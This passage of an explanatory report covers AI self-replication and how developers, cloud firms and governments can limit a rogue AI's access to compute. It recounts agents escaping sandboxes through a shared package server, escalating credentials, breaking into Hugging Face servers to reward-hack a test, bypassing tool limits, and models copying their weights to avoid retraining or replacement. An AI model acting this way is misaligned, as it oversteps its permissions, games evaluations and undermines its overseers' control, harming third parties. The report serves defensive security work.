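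According to 华尔街见闻, a criminal network called Kimwolf controlled more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. Researchers estimated that this many devices could do about as much AI work as 40 high-end GPUs. Renting 40 such GPUs costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give, so the hijacked devices are not worth much as a source of computing power. Their advantage to an AI is that no single owner could switch them all off. Zhou and Freeman think that an AI running on them might take days to double its numbers but would be hard to shut down.

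*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) collects criticisms of the study. Critics object that the experiments were too simple and that nothing replicated itself, because the model in control ran somewhere else. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems.

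The point about the controlling model is fair, because GLM-5.2 did the work while a far weaker model spread, much as Claude had installed Qwen in the Palisade experiment. If the weaker model can't do the same job, the process stops when somebody disconnects the stronger one. Of the experiments that included a break-in, the Qwen runs and Guan and colleagues' 32 GPU attempts come closest to self-replication in the strict sense, since the model that did the work also ended up on the new machine. Zhou and Freeman forecast when the small models will be able to work without the large one.

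### Do models try to replicate when nobody asks?

In every experiment so far, researchers told the agent what to do, and some models refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first link of the Palisade chain, never at the second and 78% at the third. Whether it refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task. A model that refuses an order to replicate presumably has no strong tendency to replicate, but such inconsistent refusals are a weak safeguard.

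*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closer to measuring inclination. The researchers told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. The agents had legitimate access to the cluster of machines that ran the service. Of 21 model configurations, 18 launched extra copies in at least some runs. Only seven ever found the intended solution, which was to set up the service separately, where the shutdown process could not affect it. The others mostly kept adding copies that the process then removed.

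The instructions encouraged this behavior by saying that the agent must take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and starting another copy is an obvious one. The excess copying is more notable, with Claude Sonnet 4 exceeding three copies in 90% of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, although Gemini completed the task only 20% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, some models responded to the threat of a shutdown by replicating, even though their instructions prohibited it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

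Researchers have also built tests in which a model could serve a goal it already had by copying its own weights. Air and colleagues cite work by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they were about to be replaced.

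According to Air and colleagues, however, the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Agents do sometimes change themselves in ways that nobody requested. In Guan and colleagues' network, the agent occasionally rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers kept all their containment outside the machines it could reach. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, describes an agent that replaced the model it was running on, which changes what runs on a machine but doesn't spread anything to a new one.

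### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over other people's machines without anyone telling them to. OpenAI later called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

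The agents ran in a closed environment without direct access to the internet. They got beyond it using many of the resources described in earlier sections.

They began with a shared server that OpenAI had provided for fetching software packages. The agents had legitimate logins for it, and it could connect to the outside world when they couldn't. They could also leave messages for each other on it. In May, during training, one agent that was missing a file had left a note there asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents came across such notes and started writing their own.

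The agents also found several zero-days in the package server's software and other vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. At one point they instead adapted a published exploit to a machine at OpenAI that was still vulnerable. Guan and colleagues measured this skill in FakeCorp, and here the agents used it in a real company's network.

Passwords and access keys that people had left in public were at least as useful. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents also had the login for someone's account at another company and used the account to store stolen credentials and files. They used an application that a third party had put online without requiring a login as a base for reaching other systems.

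Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They reached that level of control less than 13 hours after their first command on a single server. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

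The agents' expansion in this incident was limited in one important way: OpenAI describes no copied weights and no copy of an agent that kept itself running on outside machines. The agents took data and passwords from others and gained places to act from on outside systems, but the models ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests and shutting the models down. It has since tightened security on its research network.

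On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of the keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A break-in can thus add to the weaknesses that the next system may find.

### What the agents wanted from it

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went looking for them. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to get the score without doing the task. The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to each other.

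Even a goal as modest as passing a test led agents to seek more resources, to the point of taking control of another company's servers. They had no evident interest in surviving or multiplying. An agent that persists without limit at a task it cannot finish may seek the same resources as one that wants to escape.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the experimental model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for tools they weren't supposed to have. The probing sometimes got the task done, and training rewarded it.

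The inclination also depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffolding from OpenAI's products instead of the bare research versions. But a company that runs agents millions of times will still see behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand runs.

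## How can a developer limit what its own AI can reach?

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July by shutting down its own machines, because the models had never left them. A developer's network is the natural first place to deny resources to a misaligned AI, since it holds the weights, already loaded onto GPUs, and some of the largest pools of compute in the world. Even perfect customer checks at every cloud company and up-to-date patches on every office server would do nothing about a rogue deployment inside that network.

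Developers let AI agents into their own networks to do work. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work. Keeping agents out would mean giving up that work, so developers try to limit what each agent can reach while it does its job.

### Standards written for human thieves

The best-known security standards for AI companies began with the problem of theft by people. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five security levels. The levels range from 1, at which a developer can fend off amateurs, to 5, at which it can withstand a nation state that has made it a priority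 target.

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, which covers organised cybercriminals and insiders. This is one person's guess, because companies don't publish their levels.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls that the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. They aim to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing weights, but not "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition is about employees, but it would also fit an agent that engineers allow onto those systems. The 2025 standard therefore does not claim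 to stop a misaligned agent with that access, which is the most important case here, although many of its controls would hinder an agent as much as a human thief.

### Sandboxes and the services around them

Developers run agents in sandboxes, environments that separate a program from the rest of the network. A container is a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system, so one flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which gives a program fewer ways to escape. But it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly, and these demands accumulate when a company runs huge numbers of sandboxes during training.

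In the July incident, agents came up against several barriers in turn. OpenAI found that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network rules blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the shared package server instead.

OpenAI's plan of action, published in August 2026, requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network limits. One layer belongs to the sandbox and the other to the cluster of machines around it, so an agent that takes over the sandbox is still restricted by the cluster's rules, which it can't edit. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop jobs from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents created new entry points in its cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to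 the internet.

The plan also says that OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that agents can still reach. The package server shows why repair may not be enough. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July after finding that agents had compromised it, then rebuilt it and blocked the paths they had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt server. After 20 July OpenAI removed the server from that research environment. Thousands of agents probing a service all day need only one flaw that the developer missed, so removing the service is safer wherever the work can go on without it.

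Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and has pre-release models try to break out, so that staff can fix any weaknesses this exposes. The company asks outside testers to do the same before an evaluation, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

### No internet by default

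An agent with no route to the internet can't rent GPUs, use a stolen password on someone else's system or attack an outside server. By the end of August, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless somebody makes an exception. OpenAI is restricting its research clusters to approved destinations. Its high-risk jobs aren't allowed direct or indirect internet access, although specific workflows can use a service that supplies cached web pages.

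The word "indirect" covers the package server and anything like it. A developer can disconnect a sandbox in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to find every machine the sandbox can reach, directly or through other machines.

A mistake can also leave an AI connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online, so it didn't need to break out of the test environment. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

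The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to check that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection from a cyber evaluation's sandbox should be to the API of the model under test.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that some of these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

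Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

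Even so, Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says the cut covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. This rule is much broader than the one from August, which dealt with cyber evaluations and allowed exceptions. But it applies only to evaluations, while the October report also covers Claude's ordinary work inside the company.

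The link-shortening case suggests enforcing such limits at a gateway outside the tool the AI is using. Claude got around a restriction in its tool, but a gateway that passes traffic only to approved addresses would have blocked the link-shortening service unless someone had approved it.

### Logins that do little and expire soon

A narrowly scoped credential lets its holder do only one kind of thing, such as download packages from one folder, which limits what an agent can gain by misusing it. A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours, which limits how long it remains useful if stolen.

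OpenAI's research environment had neither protection in some important places. Many jobs shared one login for the package server. In June, agents found a flaw that let them turn this ordinary login into an administrator's. After the rebuild, on 9 July, the server issued access tokens that were valid for a year and not tied to any user. By then, OpenAI had removed the shared login from new jobs.

Short credential lifetimes don't help if an agent gets the key that signs the credentials, because the agent can then issue itself new ones. This happened at OpenAI too. The signing key needs stronger protection than any credential it signs, preferably on a machine that no agent can reach.

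Never giving the agent a credential is safer still. Anthropic tells testers to keep API keys outside the sandbox. A small program there can attach the key to each approved request, so an agent that searches its whole environment won't find the key. Someone has to build, maintain and protect that program.

Tight credentials routinely interrupt work. A login that expires after an hour will stop some jobs halfway, and one limited to a single folder will block a task that turns out to need another. Engineers on a deadline tend to solve both problems by granting longer or broader access than the task requires, and an agent may ask them to.

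### Access to weights and to compute

Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still can't get the weights without fooling the approver. By August 2026 the company had also reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights. The automated accounts matter here because an AI agent may be running under one.

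OpenAI went further with the family of experimental models behind most of the July activity. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their usual research locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys. It also stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. These were emergency measures that no company could apply to the models it sells.

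Securing a model's weights makes them harder to steal but does not prevent their use inside the company. An agent can run more copies of itself without reading the weights file, just by starting more jobs on servers that have already loaded the model.

A compute quota caps the processing power that a job or an employee can use, and anything larger needs a second person's approval. Suppose a rogue deployment claims 1% of a company's 100,000 GPUs. It could run 500 copies of a model that needs two GPUs. With a quota of eight GPUs per agent, the first agent could run only four copies. The quota should count everything an agent starts against the employee responsible for that agent, or each new account will raise the limit.

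Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's August post lists compute quotas. Both companies presumably ration GPUs among their teams already, because chips are scarce. But if the rations are designed to share chips fairly, a large research team may get thousands of GPUs that any of its agents can use. The closest published measures are narrower. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt evaluation jobs across the company.

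Compute quotas are hard to set for research, since nobody knows in advance how much a new idea will need. Low limits produce many requests for more, and a manager who gets forty a day will start approving them unread. A company could have another AI approve them, but if both run on the same model they may share faults. For a very large job, having a person approve it adds little to the cost of the compute.

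### How long would it take to upload the weights?

The lists of approved destinations limit where outgoing data may go. Anthropic's 2025 controls also cap the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic called this cap experimental, unlike most of the other controls, which follow common practice.

Limiting how fast data can leave a network makes model weights harder to steal. Passwords, source code and instructions are small enough to leave in seconds, but the weights of a leading model are very large. Even if a thief or an agent has broken through every other defence, each day the transfer takes gives staff another chance to notice the traffic and block it.

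Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. Uploading the weights would then take 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days. Without a cap, a connection of 10 gigabits a second would carry the same file in about 13 minutes. Anthropic's report gives no figure for its own cap, so these numbers are only illustrative.

| What leaves the network | No cap (10 gigabits a second) | 100 gigabytes a day | 10 gigabytes a day |
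|---|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte model | 13 minutes | 10 days | 100 days |
| The same model compressed to a quarter of its size | 3 minutes | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| 119-gigabyte model | 1.6 minutes | 29 hours | 12 days |

The last row uses the size of the larger Qwen model from the Palisade experiments. Capable models keep getting smaller, so a cap that protects this year's best model for months may protect an equally capable one for only days a few years from now.

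Compression has a similar effect. Developers routinely shrink models by storing each number less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to a quarter of its size and often reduces the model's ability only slightly. The file shrinks less if the developer already stores the weights in a compact form. It is therefore sensible to base the cap on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

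Whether 12 or 100 days is long enough depends on how quickly people notice the theft. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the company connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, 120 gigabytes could have left in those twelve days, just enough for the model in the last row and about an eighth of the one-terabyte model. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, so the example only shows how long a serious problem can go unrecognised at a leading company.

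### Traffic that has to leave

A company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers. If it sends 100 million answers a day of two kilobytes each, that is 200 gigabytes of outgoing text, 20 times the cap in the example. Raising the cap to allow for this would cut the time needed to upload a terabyte from 100 days to about five. The developer can instead send answers through a separate gateway that accepts nothing else, and keep a low cap on all other traffic from the machines that hold the weights. The protection this gives depends partly on how well the gateway can distinguish answers from other data.

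Researchers also move large datasets, logs and backups between sites. Anthropic found that setting up its controls forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. A developer can get this benefit even while the cap is still too loose to stop a whole model from being copied out.

A cap on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all machines. If 100 machines may each send out 10 gigabytes a day, together they can send out a terabyte a day without any machine exceeding its limit.

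A developer that serves its model from other companies' data centres must send them a complete copy of the weights, and its own cap no longer protects that copy. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, including approval by more than one person, code review and protection against insiders.

Even a perfect cap on outgoing data would protect only large files. Almost everything OpenAI's agents did on outside systems in July required sending only small messages, such as commands and passwords. A cap would hardly have slowed them, but a strict list of allowed destinations might have stopped them if it had also covered the package server. An agent's scaffolding is also small enough to be sent out under almost any cap, and it could then run elsewhere on a different model.

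### What isolation takes away

OpenAI says that its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time. Some jobs needed web pages or software packages. As a compromise, the package server let agents install packages without contacting the public internet themselves.

Removing such access can encourage an agent to look for a way out. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one of its agents an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. It kept trying for a long time and eventually attacked the package server, one of the few tools it had. OpenAI found that such probing was especially common when agents lacked tools or internet access they expected to have.

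This is a better argument for preparing tasks well than for leaving the internet on. If a developer puts the necessary files into the sandbox beforehand, the agent can finish its work without a connection. Anthropic asks its testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. Doing this for training takes a lot of work because the tasks vary so much. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and configuration errors, and put those environments back only after fixing them.

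Security also takes people away from other work. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles. In the hardening effort that began in April 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. After the July incidents, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company that expects its rivals to keep going will find such pauses harder to accept.

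An offline test may also give a less realistic picture of what a model can do, since real attackers can look things up. Stored copies of documentation and simulated websites can restore much of that realism. Disconnection looks well justified for evaluations and training, where staff choose the task in advance, because spending a few days preparing files is a smaller problem than an intrusion into another company's servers.

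Deciding what an agent can reach is harder when it helps employees with daily work. The developer can't set up a sandbox in advance with everything the agent will need, because the engineer using it doesn't yet know which documents, repositories or test machines the work will require. These agents are useful because they can reach many systems, and some of those systems may be close to where the model weights are stored or able to start large computing jobs.

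Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which aren't connected to any outside network. A model under development could run this way, though copies that answer customers over the internet can't. The experimental model behind most of the July activity would have been a good candidate, since only a small number of staff used it.

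## Can rented, bought and stolen compute be closed to an AI?

An AI outside its developer's network, or a person who releases an agent on purpose, can rent, buy or steal processors. By December 2026 the United States, home to the largest cloud companies and the chip designer Nvidia, had several rules on who may use advanced AI chips. Nearly all of these rules aim to keep the chips away from Chinese companies, so they hinder a rogue AI only when it uses methods similar to a smuggler's.

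### How a cloud company would check its customers

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from January 2024, is the fullest American design for a know-your-customer check on rented compute. When somebody opened an account, the cloud company would have to find out whether the customer or its owners were foreign. If so, it would collect details such as name, address and source of payment, verify the customer's identity, and keep the records in case law enforcement asked for them. Foreign resellers would have to do the same with their own customers. Similar requirements already exist in other industries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

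The identity checks had no minimum purchase. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 provisionally defined "large" as 10²⁶ calculations in one training run. Nvidia's H100, the kind of GPU that ran the larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a single H100 would need about 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach that threshold. A rogue AI that rented GPUs only to run a model that was already trained would not have triggered a report.

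President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An order Trump had signed in 2021 still gave the department a basis for the identity checks, but no final rule appears to have followed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

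*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with four jobs: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules, for example by closing an account. A cloud company already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. These records can be enough for the company to notice a customer training a huge model without reading any of the customer's data. They are much less useful for detecting a rogue agent that rents two GPUs, because it would look like any small firm running a chatbot.

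The owner of the chips may also be several steps away from whoever is using them. The security vendor ThreatDown (2026) mapped online shops that sell AI services to criminals and found that they relied on well-known companies, including Google Cloud, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Alibaba, which didn't know what they were supplying. Each supplier could have verified its direct customer perfectly and still not known that criminals were using its services.

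### American law on remote access

Until recently, American export controls hardly touched rented compute. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, did not consider cloud computing an export, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. However, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, BIS had warned in May 2025 that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer's model was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

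On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips and punish violations, as it already does for physical exports. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, supports the bill's aim but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

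BIS then acted without it. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

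On the usual scale in American export rules, an H100 counts for about 15,800 points, which would put the limit at roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to run 380 copies of the larger Qwen model at two GPUs each. The limit also applies only to customers headquartered in China, so it would not cover a rogue AI that rented through a shell company in Singapore, however much compute it used.

Congress may soon put similar limits into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, including language on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, so American law still didn't generally require cloud companies to verify ordinary customers'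 identities.

### Payment without a bank, and people who lend their names

Cloud companies that ask for a payment card rely partly on a check that the customer's bank has already made, and paying in cryptocurrency removes that check. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that governments can stop a payment or freeze an account through a bank, but a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin has no intermediary that could do either. Governments regulate the exchanges where people swap crypto for ordinary money instead, but some exchanges enforce the rules poorly or operate in countries that have none. The issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze coins, but money launderers still use them.

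An AI that holds cryptocurrency doesn't need an exchange if the seller of compute accepts it directly. Some online marketplaces let GPU owners rent their hardware to strangers, and some of these accept crypto and ask for little proof of identity. Payments made by programs are also becoming less unusual. Marino and Juels list several projects meant to make them routine, including an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins.

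This is a reason to put the legal duty on the seller of the compute rather than on the payment system. Authorities may be unable to reverse a crypto payment, but a seller has chips at a physical location in a country with courts. The weakness is that a marketplace may have thousands of small sellers in dozens of countries, some of which won't enforce the duty.

A human front is harder to deal with, because somebody who opens an account in their own name for another party will pass an identity check. Banks have the same problem with people who move money for criminals, and they look for accounts whose activity doesn't fit the owner. A cloud company could do this too, for example by phoning a retired dentist who suddenly rents 200 GPUs. Renting two would probably be for a hobby and wouldn't justify a call. Still, a front can lose interest, go to the police or face prosecution, so an AI that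 needs one is easier to stop than one that doesn't.

### Knowing where the chips are

Large purchases of chips are easier to track than rentals, because the chips need a building and a lot of electricity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which became the point of control for nuclear weapons. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips, and confirm that old chips reported as scrapped really were. Such a registry would record each chip's owner and location.

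Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of such measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They rated tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres as high, meaning there were no technological hurdles. They rated location checks that use secure features in the chip as low, meaning there was no working prototype.

Remote checks of a chip's location usually rely on signal delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's answer one millisecond after sending it a message, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, provided the answer really comes from that chip. Network delays make real estimates rougher. Voltgrid News'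 *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would begin to require such checks from some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that newer cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, will have to use Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines signal delay with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The tool is software that runs on machines the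 customer controls, and Barnett and colleagues warn that software monitoring may be easier to subvert than other kinds.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from the companies, or signals that show a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it.

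In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, makes two sensible complaints about the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also allows "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date could move smuggled chips beforehand.

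The US has abandoned broader export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration stopped enforcing it. BIS said that the rule would have stifled innovation and treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department dropped a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips to any country. The remaining controls depend on the buyer. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), sellers still need a licence if the user or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

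Tracking where chips are does little against an AI that rents or hijacks a GPU, because the chip stays where its owner said it would be. Tracking would help against human allies of the AI who tried to fill an undeclared data centre with smuggled chips. Authorities could also use a registry to find the big clusters if they ever needed to shut some down.

### The trouble with a remote off-switch

Some proposals go further and would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia rejects this. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hidden switch built into hardware is a vulnerability that the chip's owner couldn't remove and that hackers and hostile governments would try to find. He cited the Clipper chip, an American design from the 1990s that gave officials access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers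 found flaws in it, and hardly anybody bought it.

A misaligned AI makes this objection stronger. A smuggler would only want to disable the switch on a few chips, but an AI that learned how to send the shutdown command could turn off the computers of the people trying to stop it, including the ones that run their defensive AI systems.

Supporters of tracking can answer that the Chip Security Act calls for a mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether somebody has diverted a chip, and that a chip can provide this without an off switch. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking tool suggests that the company accepts the distinction between tracking a chip and being able to turn it off, at least for software.

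If people do want a switch, it could work through permits instead of commands. A chip would run only while it held a signed permit, which would expire unless renewed. An intruder could not then shut down the world's chips quickly. But whoever stole the signing key could issue permits forever, and an attacker who blocked new permits could still shut the chips down slowly, as their existing permits expired. A switch in the building, operated by staff who can also reach the power supply, avoids most of these problems. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, such as kill switches, as technically ready, and controls inside the chip as far from ready.

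### What thieves already obtain

Criminals have stolen computing power for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns coins for doing calculations, and it pays well when somebody else covers the electricity or cloud bill. In 2023 Microsoft reported attacks that had cost individual organisations more than $300,000 in computing charges. At the prices Air and colleagues give for two H100s, $300,000 would now pay for running 50 to 80 copies of the larger Qwen model for a month.

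A case that American prosecutors announced in 2024 shows the kind of fraud that identity checks would have to catch. A man in Nebraska set up real companies, with real paperwork, and used them to open accounts with two large cloud providers. He needed no exploit, because he persuaded the providers to give him more capacity and more time to pay. He mined cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million in about eight months and left $3.5 million in unpaid bills. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, $3.5 million would rent 300 to 600 of them for eight months.

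The miner got back less than a third of what the compute cost. An AI running copies of itself on stolen GPUs wouldn't have to turn the compute into money first, so the same theft would be worth more to it. But many illicit miners use ordinary processors, so counting hijacked machines overstates how much of this compute would help an AI expand.

A newer kind of theft targets access to a model rather than to chips. The security company Sysdig named it LLMjacking in 2024 and estimated that a thief who used one victim's account to its limits could cost the victim $46,000 a day. Stolen access of this kind suits an agent that has no GPU of its own.

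Criminals have tried to automate the theft of compute. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, relays an analysis that the security company Symantec published in October 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet. Somebody mistook it for a real one and sent it the full instructions for an autonomous agent, with about 74 functions for finding and breaking into servers. In a mode called Skynet, the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without a human. It was meant to find vulnerable machines, infect them and install mining software, while the owner of the hijacked model paid for the model's computation.

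The decoy carried out none of the instructions, and the researchers found no confirmed victims. The intercepted history contained three earlier attempts against a legal training site, in which the agent found nothing it could exploit. The incident is therefore better evidence of what criminals want to build than of what they can do. The agent was also following orders. Marino and Juels mention a case closer to misalignment, in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to.

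Cloud account owners can do a lot to limit compute theft without any new law. An account with a low spending limit is of little use to a thief, and an alarm on unusual GPU use can help the owner stop the theft within hours. Cloud companies could make such limits the default with little inconvenience to small businesses, which would have to ask before their accounts could start 50 GPUs.

### One copy or ten thousand

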